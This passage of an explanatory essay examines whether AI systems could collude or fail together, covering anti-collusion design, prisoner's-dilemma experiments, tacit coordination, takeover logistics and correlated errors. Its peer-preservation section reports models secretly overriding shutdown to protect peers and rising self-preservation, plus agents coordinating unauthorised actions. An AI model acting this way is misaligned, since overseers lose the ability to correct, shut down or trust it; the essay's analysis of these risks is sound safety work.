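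One developer's AIs may all come from a single training run, which could give them similar values and make deals among them easier than deals with people. They might then act together long before rival developers' models could, even if AIs in general followed Barnett's gradual trend.

### Making collusion hard

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can prevent collusion. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion becomes harder as the actors differ more in their capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles, and as those roles set them against each other, as with auditors, competitors and "red teams" that look for flaws. Adding actors can also make it harder. Drexler thinks these conditions are easier to arrange among AIs than among people.

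The manager of the company with four AI systems could apply this to purchasing. A model from another developer would check each order without knowing which system had placed it, and would earn its reward by finding real faults. The manager could also wipe its memory after every check. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* proposed a similar setup in which an AI receives only the information it needs, can't tell who sent a request or whether anyone is watching, and forgets each request afterwards. Such an AI would struggle to keep a bargain because it wouldn't remember making one.

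Designers can also give AI systems roles in which collusion would achieve little. If an AI only suggests which step a proof-checking program should try next, bad suggestions waste time but can't make a false proof pass.

Suppose each AI that learns of a plot has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The plot stays secret 81% of the time if two AIs learn of it, but only 12% of the time if twenty do. But twenty copies of one model might all make the same choice, in which case the plot would stay secret 90% of the time no matter how many copies knew.

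Drexler and Yudkowsky are mostly discussing different systems. Drexler's proposal concerns AIs that answer questions within limits that people set, while Yudkowsky doubts that such limits would hold against minds much better than ours. Companies also have commercial reasons to remove Drexler's barriers, because agents with lasting memories and shared files get more work done. Nobody can yet test what superintelligences would do, but researchers have tested weaker forms of several of these ideas on current models.

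### Telling models that they are alike

If similar minds can coordinate by expecting to choose alike, a model should cooperate more when it learns that the other player thinks as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested this on nine models with the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Unlike in Affonso's experiments, the game lasted a single round, so neither player could reward or punish the other's choice later.

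The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They also said that the other agent had the same information and that both were independently trying to maximise their own points. Each model made its choice ten times at each similarity level.

| Model | With no mention of similarity | As the reported similarity rises |
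|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.5 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Moves to full cooperation, which it reaches somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Keeps defecting, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices | Cooperates slightly more |

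The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest, since it nearly always considered their own points and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As the reported similarity rose, more of them made the inference in *A Common-Sense Case* that two similar reasoners would make the same choice, so each should make the choice that was best if both made it.

GPT 5.4 mini also accepted that the other player would reason as it did, but drew the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both players will see this and defect. Whether two AIs cooperate therefore depends on whether they reason evidentially or causally, as well as on whether they think alike. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. If that trend continues,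 cooperation based on evidential reasoning may become more common.

### How alike is alike enough?

The standard symbols for the four payoffs are *T* for a lone defector, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for a lone cooperator. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Let *b* be the probability that if one player changes its plan, the other makes the same change.

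Suppose both players plan to cooperate and one considers defecting instead. With probability *b* the other defects too, and the first player gets *P*. Otherwise the other still cooperates, and the first player gets *T*. Defecting doesn't pay if

*R* ≥ *bP* + (1 − *b*)*T*

which rearranges to

*b* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Affonso's experiments, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. At *b* = 0.6, defecting earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 points on average, less than the 3 points from cooperating. At *b* = 0.4, defecting earns 3.4 points on average, so a self-interested player defects.

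This covers only a switch to outright defection. A player could also defect some of the time, and cooperation is stable in Kundu and colleagues' sense only if that doesn't pay either. Suppose a player defects with a small probability ε, so the other defects with probability *b*ε. The first player gains about ε(*T* − *R*) from its own defections and loses about *b*ε(*R* − *S*) from the other's. Cooperation therefore also requires

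*b* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 2/3, and full cooperation is stable only if *b* reaches the larger of the two thresholds. At *b* = 0.6, a player who defects a sixth of the time averages about 3.02 points, slightly more than the 3 points from always cooperating. Players still cooperate some of the time below the threshold. At *b* = 0.5, each player cooperates two-thirds of the time in the stable outcome. In the experiment, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both thresholds are 1/2.

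Six of the nine models behaved roughly as this calculation predicts, though they needed somewhat more similarity. This may be because a few of the written calculations assumed that a player who didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one. On that assumption, cooperating gives the higher expected reward only above 75% similarity. Kundu and colleagues also tested larger rewards for mutual cooperation, which lowered the threshold to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time at reported similarities of 10% to 30%, but GPT 5.4 mini still defected every time.

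The thresholds also show when a conspiracy between similar AIs would be fragile. Suppose two conspirators would get 5 each by sharing what they seized, but a traitor could take it all, so that *T* is 10 and *S* is 0. The larger threshold is then (10 − 5) / (5 − 0) = 1, so full cooperation is stable only between exact copies. If neither valued the second half much, *T* might be only 6. With *P* at 1, the threshold would drop to 20%, and fairly different AIs could cooperate. A belief in shared reasoning is therefore a much better basis for cooperation between AIs with modest wants than between AIs that want everything.

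### Cooperation on weak evidence

Some models cooperated even without evidence that the other player thought like them. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes did so when the researchers told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls, which are unrelated to how a player thinks. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated because of them.

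Wording also affected the models' choices. When the researchers described the same score as a percentage of difference, Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. Adding a third player made cooperation harder for most of the five models tested. When three players could each contribute to a common pool, only Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%, and Haiku stopped contributing altogether. A conspiracy of many AIs that relied on similarity would be at least as hard to sustain.

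Kundu and colleagues then measured how alike five of the models were and had them play one another using the real similarity scores. Some scores were based on how often the models gave the same answers, and others on one model's assessment of another's answers and explanations. On a very hard academic exam, the models often gave different answers, so their similarity scores were low. Given those scores, they averaged 1.02 points, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. When the scores came from the models' own assessments of their similarity on the same exam, the scores were much higher and the models averaged 1.62 points.

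Models from different developers can cooperate in a one-off dilemma because they overestimate how alike they are. This cooperation could help a user whose agent deals with a stranger's agent, but it could also help two agents collude against their users. Kundu and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with false similarity scores. Cooperation in this game harmed nobody, so the results don't show how many models would still cooperate if that meant harming people.

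### Choosing the same thing without talking

Coordination can also fail among agents who all want to cooperate. In one simple game, two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. They have no conflict of interest, but random guesses would match only once in a hundred tries. People do much better because they pick a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point.

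In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than twenty models questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured success by the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If six of ten players choose one answer and four choose another, that chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 47%.

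The models often matched or beat the human players. When told to coordinate, the models the researchers examined most closely did about as well as the people in Amsterdam, but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where the questions relied more on shared culture. The models tended to choose options that were central in the list or stood out in some other formal way. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, they performed at or above the human level.

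More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. One model, GPT-oss-120B, wrote increasingly long justifications and then often chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. This counts against a simple version of the claim that better reasoners coordinate more easily, but it doesn't refute the claim about superintelligences, which might realise that a shuffled list makes the first option a bad choice.

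Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families, because their answers varied less. Models from two rival developers would therefore be at some disadvantage if they tried to conspire without communicating, though the cultural prompt shows that a small change in instructions can remove much of that disadvantage.

In a bargaining game, Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B's choices with those of students who had played it earlier. The model reached agreement about as well as a simple strategy designed to cooperate. Some current AIs can coordinate tacitly both with people and with each other, whereas Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to shut humans out.

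### When copies need to do different things

An AI system should be able to predict identical copies of itself most easily. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this by having thirteen models play single-round games against copies of themselves, with no communication. They told each copy that the other players were running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 meant the copies did only as well as independent players would in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone.

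In two-player games that rewarded making the same choice, many of the models beat the independent benchmark. But when the players had to make different choices, several of the smaller, open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies' reasoning led to the same option.

If two copies have the same instructions and nothing distinguishes them, their choices can differ only if they choose at random, and with two options they will differ at most half the time. Ten such copies trying to divide ten tasks among themselves, one each, would succeed about once in 2,800 attempts. A takeover would need some agents to raise money, others to acquire servers and others to hide the evidence, so thinking alike would not be enough. The copies would also need to exchange messages, follow a leader, or at least each have a different number.

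The two frontier models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not have this trouble and beat the benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini achieved the best possible joint result in five of the seven types. So not all models have this weakness, and it may disappear as they improve.

Larger groups did much worse. Sinishaw and colleagues put copies of the open-weight models into two teams of two or three. When each agent had three options, almost all the models fell below the independent benchmark in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the two frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so the study doesn't show whether those would also have done poorly.

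### Do models protect one another?

A model might also help another without any bargain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested sometimes defied their instructions in order to stop another model from being shut down. They did so more often for peers that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%. Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) gives a rate of 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash with a friendly peer on one measure, and up to 97% for Gemini 3 Pro on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and call the shutdown unethical, while other models acted in secret.

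These rates don't show that models are loyal to AIs as a class. The abstract of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes the protected system only as "another model". A blog post by the company Cierra quotes Gemini 3 calling the model it protected "Gemini Agent 2", which suggests at least some of the peers were from the protector's own family. To show that Claude would protect Gemini, or the reverse, researchers would need to vary the peer's family and keep everything else the same.

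According to Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, the researchers considered two explanations for why models protected other AIs: a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, compared these explanations by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, protection of humans did not differ significantly from protection of AIs. This favours the general reluctance to harm, at least for these models. That reluctance is still a problem for anyone who needs an honest assessment of a bad AI system, but a model with this tendency might protect humans from an AI just as readily.

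The replication confirmed that models protect friendly peers more, but not the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different numbers when they reran their Gemini tests with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had altered the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore best treated as the result for one model in one situation at one time.

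Another experiment, reported in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found more variety among four models. Some secretly overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on ethical grounds, and some fully complied. The presence of a peer also made some models protect themselves more. GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. A developer who tests each model alone could therefore badly underestimate how often it will protect itself in a team.

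An AI system can protect a peer without coordinating with it. If a company's coding system inflates the help-desk system's score to save it from replacement, the help-desk system may do nothing and not even know. Such protection could still make coordination easier, because a checker that was reluctant to get a peer shut down would be less likely to report it for conspiring.

AI agents have worked together without permission in at least one case. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had built a message board and taken unauthorised actions to help one another. They didn't need to read each other's code or reason about similar minds, because they could leave messages. All of them came from one developer, so the case shows that one company's agents can coordinate against instructions, but not whether rival companies' agents would.

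## When do differences among systems lower risk, and when do they raise it?

AI systems can cause harm together without coordinating, because systems with the same fault may fail at the same time. Differences among systems make simultaneous failures less likely, but they also make it more likely that at least one system fails. Whether differences lower or raise the risk therefore depends on how many systems must fail to cause the harm.

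Take five AI systems that screen invoices, each with a 10% chance of accepting a forged one. If they always behave alike, either all five accept a given forgery or none does. If they fail independently, one system's failure tells you nothing about the others, and the chances are quite different:

| The harm requires | Identical systems | Independent systems | Calculation for independent systems |
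|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 10% | 41% | 1 − 0.9⁵ |
| Three or more failures | 10% | 0.9% | 10(0.1³)(0.9²) + 5(0.1⁴)(0.9) + 0.1⁵ |
| Five failures | 10% | 0.001% | 0.1⁵ |

In both cases, each forgery causes an average of 0.5 system failures. Variety changes only how those failures are grouped. Identical systems rarely fail, but when they do, they all fail at once, while independent systems usually fail one at a time.

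The company's setup determines which row applies. If any one system can pay an invoice by itself, a single failure is enough to lose the money, and five independent systems are about four times as risky as five identical ones. If the company pays only when most of the systems accept the invoice, independent systems are less than a tenth as risky as identical ones.

### Can sound systems stop a rogue one?

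In the classic takeover story, one rogue system is enough, so variety seems to make a takeover more likely. The usual reply is that the other systems would step in. We can combine both points in a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned and attempting a takeover. An attempt always succeeds if most of the systems are misaligned. Otherwise, the aligned systems stop it with probability *q*.

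With identical systems, the chance of takeover is 10%, because no sound system is left to resist. With independent systems, there is a 40.1% chance that one or two are misaligned and a 0.9% chance that three or more are:

P(takeover) = 0.401 × (1 − *q*) + 0.009

If the sound systems stop 90% of attempts, the chance of takeover is about 5%, half what it was with identical systems. If they stop only half, it is about 21%. Variety lowers the risk only if they stop more than about 77% of attempts. With fifty independent systems, at least one is almost certain to be misaligned, and the sound ones have to stop about 90% of attempts for variety to lower the risk. For a harm that other systems can't undo, like the release of an engineered virus, the share of attempts they stop, *q*, may be close to zero.

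### When most systems are likely to fail

If 1,000 independent systems each have a 10% chance of failing, about 100 will fail. A harm that requires 50 failures is almost certain, and one that requires 200 is almost impossible. If the systems are identical, they all fail together, so each harm has a 10% chance. In a large group, variety therefore raises the risk of harms that require fewer failures than the average number that occur, and lowers the risk of harms that require more.

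Variety among systems can make a majority vote worse when each system is more likely to fail than not. If each of five systems has a 60% chance of failing, a majority fails 60% of the time when the systems are identical and 68% of the time when they fail independently. With 101 independent systems, the figure is about 98%. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is right more often than not, and less reliable if each is wrong more often than not.

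Someone who thinks any new AI model is more likely than not to be misaligned can't expect most models in a varied group to be sound. They still have a reason to want variety if one sound model would be enough to protect people. If each of five models has a 60% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 8% when they are independent and 60% when they are identical.

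### Partly alike

Real systems fall between identical and independent. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0 for independent systems and 1 for identical ones. For example, ρ is 0.2 if the five systems behave identically on a random fifth of occasions and independently on the rest.

| Correlation | At least one fails | Most fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 2.7% | 2% |
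| 0.5 | 25% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes all five systems about 2,000 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. It has much less effect on the chance that at least one fails. An engineer who assumes independence will therefore be badly wrong mainly about the risk of disasters that several systems were supposed to prevent.

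Correlation also limits what adding more systems can achieve. Score each system 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has a variance of σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of failure, and each pair of scores has a covariance of ρσ². The share of *N* systems that fail is the average of their scores. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, its variance comes from adding up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances and dividing by *N*²:

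Var(average) = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term on the right shrinks as *N* grows, but ρσ² stays the same. With *p* at 10%, σ² is 0.09. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.054 for five systems and can never fall below 0.045, the variance for two independent systems.

One can express the same limit as an *effective number* of systems, meaning how many independent systems would give an average with the same variance:

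*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Five systems with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more systems can never raise that above 1/ρ, or 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones by this measure. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models that were each right about 82% of the time reached only 82.93% by majority vote, compared with the roughly 91% expected if they had been independent.

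The formula is easy to misuse. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives a direct ratio of variances for the average error only if the systems' errors have equal variances, which fails when some systems are much more reliable than others. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the answers of five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which by the formula makes them worth about 1.6 independent models. But models can agree because they are all right, so a correlation between answers doesn't measure shared mistakes.

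### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

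Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

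Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of these failures came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which made them vulnerable to rounding errors. Each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times. Two systems can therefore share a flaw and still usually fail on different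 occasions.

The students' backgrounds don't explain the overlap. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others also made. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. Diversity still helped a lot in the experiment, though the finding is sometimes taken to mean that diversity is useless. The published counts imply that a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, while a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. If failures had been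 independent, the pair would have failed together about 0.4 times. A second program therefore made a complete failure roughly 50 times less likely, far short of the roughly 2,000-fold gain expected under independence.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs using majority voting were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

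*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits the method using programs that AI agents write. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a test by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three such programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also notes that different programs can correct one another's mistakes in carrying out a specification, but not a mistake in the specification itself. If a manager gives five different purchasing systems the same out-of-date list of approved suppliers, all five may approve the same bad order.

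### Hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained, in 1985, why separate work doesn't produce separate failures. In their model, as Littlewood and colleagues present it, every case *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), which is the chance that a program picked at random from all those people might write would fail on it. Two programs that people write separately do fail independently on any given case, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². But nobody knows which case will come next. Averaging over all the cases gives:

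P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared average is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies from case to case, and it is never negative. So unless every case is equally hard, two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose one forged invoice in five is skilful. A skilful forgery fools each screening system half the time, and a clumsy one never fools any. Each system then fails on 10% of forgeries, as before. Two systems both fail on 1/5 × 1/4 = 5% of forgeries, instead of the 1% we would expect if their failures were independent. This happens even though the systems haven't influenced each other, because one system's failure shows that the forgery is skilful, which makes the other system more likely to fail.

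With five such systems, the chance that at least one fails is 19%, and the chance that all fail is 0.6%. The chance that most fail is 10%, the same as for five copies of a single system. A company that paid for five separately built systems and let them vote would therefore gain no reliability. If instead one forgery in six is skilful and fools each system 60% of the time, each system still fails on 10% of forgeries overall, but a majority fails on 11.4%, which is worse than using a single system. Variety can therefore make a majority vote less reliable even when every system is reliable on average, because the systems may be unreliable on one kind of case.

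In the first of these examples, the correlation is 0.44, the chance that most systems fail is 10%, and the chance that all fail is 0.6%. If the systems had instead behaved identically on a random 44% of occasions, the correlation would have been the same, but the chances would have been 4.9% and 4.4%. Judging how safe a group is therefore requires knowing what makes its members fail together, as well as the correlation.

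A shared training method can make many models misaligned at once, even if their developers work separately. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance that current methods leave 60% of models misaligned, and that otherwise they leave none misaligned. Each model then has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and the chance that most of five models are misaligned is 11.4%. Risk estimates should therefore treat doubt about whether a shared method works as a source of correlation among models.

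### Systems that find different things hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programmers find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller asked what happens if they don't. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), they let programs come from different methods of development, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, and gave each method its own difficulty for each case. For one program from method A and one from method B:

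P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose skilful forgeries of one kind fool only the A system, and those of another kind fool only the B system. The two are then never wrong together, whereas independent systems sometimes would be. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in practice, but they think two methods will always differ at least a little, so mixing equally reliable ones should do better than Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests.

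Littlewood and Miller proved that if a harm requires every system to fail, and the methods are equally good and equally different, it is best to spread the systems across the methods as evenly as possible. With five systems and three methods, two systems from method A, two from B and one from C are better than three from A, one from B and one from C. The result doesn't carry over to majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues note that a vote among three programs from different methods can be worse than a vote among three from a single method, even when every program is equally reliable.

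For the invoice screeners, adding a second language model from another company may help little if both models were trained on similar text and miss the same forgeries. A simple rule that blocks payment to any bank account opened in the past month is much less intelligent than either model, but it doesn't depend on how convincing the invoice looks. Combining checks that have different weaknesses can therefore protect a company better than combining more capable checks that share the same ones.

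### Banks that all spread their risks alike

A firm can make itself safer in a way that also makes it more like other firms. Beale and colleagues studied this among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank that spreads its money over many assets is less likely to fail. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they are more likely to fail together, and the damage tends to grow faster than the number of failures.

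An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each asset independently has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 80%. A bank fails if it loses at least a quarter of its money.

| What two banks hold | Each bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each holds one asset, different from the other's | 10% | 1% |
| Both split their money between the same two assets | 4.6% | 4.6% |
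| Each splits its money between two assets that the other doesn't hold | 4.6% | 0.2% |

When the banks move from holding one asset each to holding the same two assets, each more than halves its own risk of failing, but the chance that both fail rises more than fourfold. The public is worse off if two banks failing together do more than five times as much damage as one failing alone. Each bank would still want to make the move, because it looks at its own chance of failing.

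The last row is best for everybody. Beale and colleagues call this "a more diverse diversification" and suggest that regulators could reward it. *Systemic risk from investment similarities*, a later study of investment funds, notes that funds can reach the same level of diversification in several ways, some of which leave them with much more in common than others do.

Companies that use AI could have the same problem. Suppose a hundred companies each screen their invoices by a vote among the same three leading models. Each company may be better protected than it would be with any one of those models, and none depends on a single developer. But because they all use the same checks, a forged invoice that fools two of the three models will get past all hundred companies.

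### What 256 agents might cost

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, tried to estimate the financial cost of uniformity among AI agents. They simulated agents that handle customers' requests and sometimes make costly mistakes, then calculated how much money a firm would have to set aside to cover its recoverable losses 99% of the time.

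- For one agent alone, it would need $2,245.
- For 256 independent agents, it would need $153 per agent.
- For 256 agents on one base model, it would need $782 per agent.

That comes to about $39,000 for the independent agents and about $200,000 for those on one model. The average loss is $59 per agent, and the independent agents need only a modest margin above that because they have their bad days at different times.

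In the simulation, an attack hits each agent in 3% of its working sessions. Agent *i* comes under attack when

√*r* × *F* + √(1 − *r*) × ε<sub>*i*</sub>

falls below a fixed threshold. *F* is a random number that the whole fleet shares, ε<sub>*i*</sub> is a random number of the agent's own, and *r* is 0.55. An attack raises the chance that any one step does financial harm from 0.4% to 18%. When *F* is very low, many agents come under attack at once, and adding more agents on the same model does nothing to average that out. This is the term ρσ² in the formula for variance, expressed in dollars.

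Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative, and $782 is not an estimate for any real firm. They chose the strength of the shared factor, so the calculation shows what follows if agents on one model are strongly correlated, but it is not evidence that they are. The independent fleet is also idealized. A firm that divided its agents among several developers' models would probably need between $153 and $782, depending on how much those models' failures overlap.

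When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation *r* from 0.55 to 0.80 in the simulation, a single agent still stayed within every limit they had set for it. A firm that tests its agents one at a time therefore won't see how correlation affects the fleet.

Deliberate attacks are another reason to avoid relying on one model. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model is an attractive target because the attacker's gain can grow with the number of agents, while the effort of finding the flaw stays the same. Using different models reduces that gain, but it can also help an attacker who needs only one way in. For example, if five different agents can all read a document, a thief has five sets of weaknesses to try.

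### What variety costs

Adding different systems often means adding worse ones. Suppose a company's best screening system misses 10% of forgeries, and it adds two others that each miss 30%. Even if the three fail independently, a majority vote would miss 13.2% of forgeries, so the company would do better using only its best system. Kohli found the same effect in practice. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the best AI judge was right 84.2% of the time, while a vote among nine judges was right 77.7%.

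That comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because Kohli could choose it after seeing the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on that set of questions, but Qwen3-32B was best on another. A company that doesn't know which system will be best for its own work may reasonably accept slightly worse average performance to avoid relying on a bad choice.

Littlewood and colleagues describe the same trade-off for two programs when harm occurs only if both fail. If the second development method is much less reliable than the first, one program from each can be worse than two from the better method. Two inferior methods can also make the best pair, because their programs fail on such different cases. To tell which situation they are in, designers need detailed figures on how each method's programs fail, which they seldom have.

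Variety also requires more testing. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one case in 1,000, a tester needs to see it handle about 4,600 representative cases without a failure. If the tester divides those cases among five models, 920 each, and sees no failures, they can be 99% confident only that each model fails on no more than one case in 200. Ruling out joint failures takes even more testing. Two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million, and confirming that directly would take about 4.6 million cases. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where failures must be extremely rare, experiments can't justify the assumption that separate programs fail independently.

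Different systems also disagree, and somebody has to decide what happens when they do. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. This is sensible when crews can land without the system. If two independent programs each failed 10% of the time, they would disagree 18% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. Two identical programs would never disagree, but they would fail together 10% of the time. Using different programs is safer but interrupts work much more often, and a company under pressure to get work done may be tempted to switch the comparison off.

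Keeping systems different can also interfere with other safeguards. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

Finally, different systems that work side by side can clash. If each of the ten pairs among five systems had an independent 2% chance of a harmful misunderstanding, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Five copies of one model are more likely to share conventions. The two models in Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment clashed because they had learned to pull over to opposite sides of the road. Giving both models the same traffic rule would fix this, and they would still differ as much as before in what they find hard.

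## Do different models fail on the same cases?

A second AI system adds protection only if it gets some cases right that the first gets wrong. Researchers studied a version of this question before companies had many language models to choose from, under the name *algorithmic monoculture*, which means many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines how this can leave employers worse off. If employers share a ranking that places a good applicant too low, they may all overlook her, whereas one of them might notice her if they used separate rankings. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) is more concerned with the applicant, whom every employer might reject because of the same mistake. It also proposes that models built from shared components would tend to give correlated results.

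Companies can now choose among models from many developers. That removes the monoculture only if those models make different mistakes.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face had 349 models' answers to 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that both got right because two very accurate models agree most of the time whether or not they share any faults.

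On HELM, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face the figure was only 42%, but most of its questions had nine wrong options, and random picks would match about 13% of the time. A standard way to correct for this is to divide the agreement above chance by the most that there could be:

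(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

That gives 0.40 for HELM and 0.34 for Hugging Face, so the two leaderboards differ much less than 60% and 42% suggest.

On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that two models of average accuracy would agree about 60% of the time if they came from different developers, and about 62% if they came from the same one. Two models from different developers would agree about 74% of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A company that buys the best model from each of two developers may therefore get a more similar pair than one that buys two average models from the same developer.

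Two model names may also refer to the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong together. Two models could have almost no failures in common and still choose the same wrong option on the few they share. The company's invoice screeners can only accept or reject, so when two screeners are both wrong, they always give the same wrong answer. The manager needs to know how often both are wrong.

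### Agreement between accurate models

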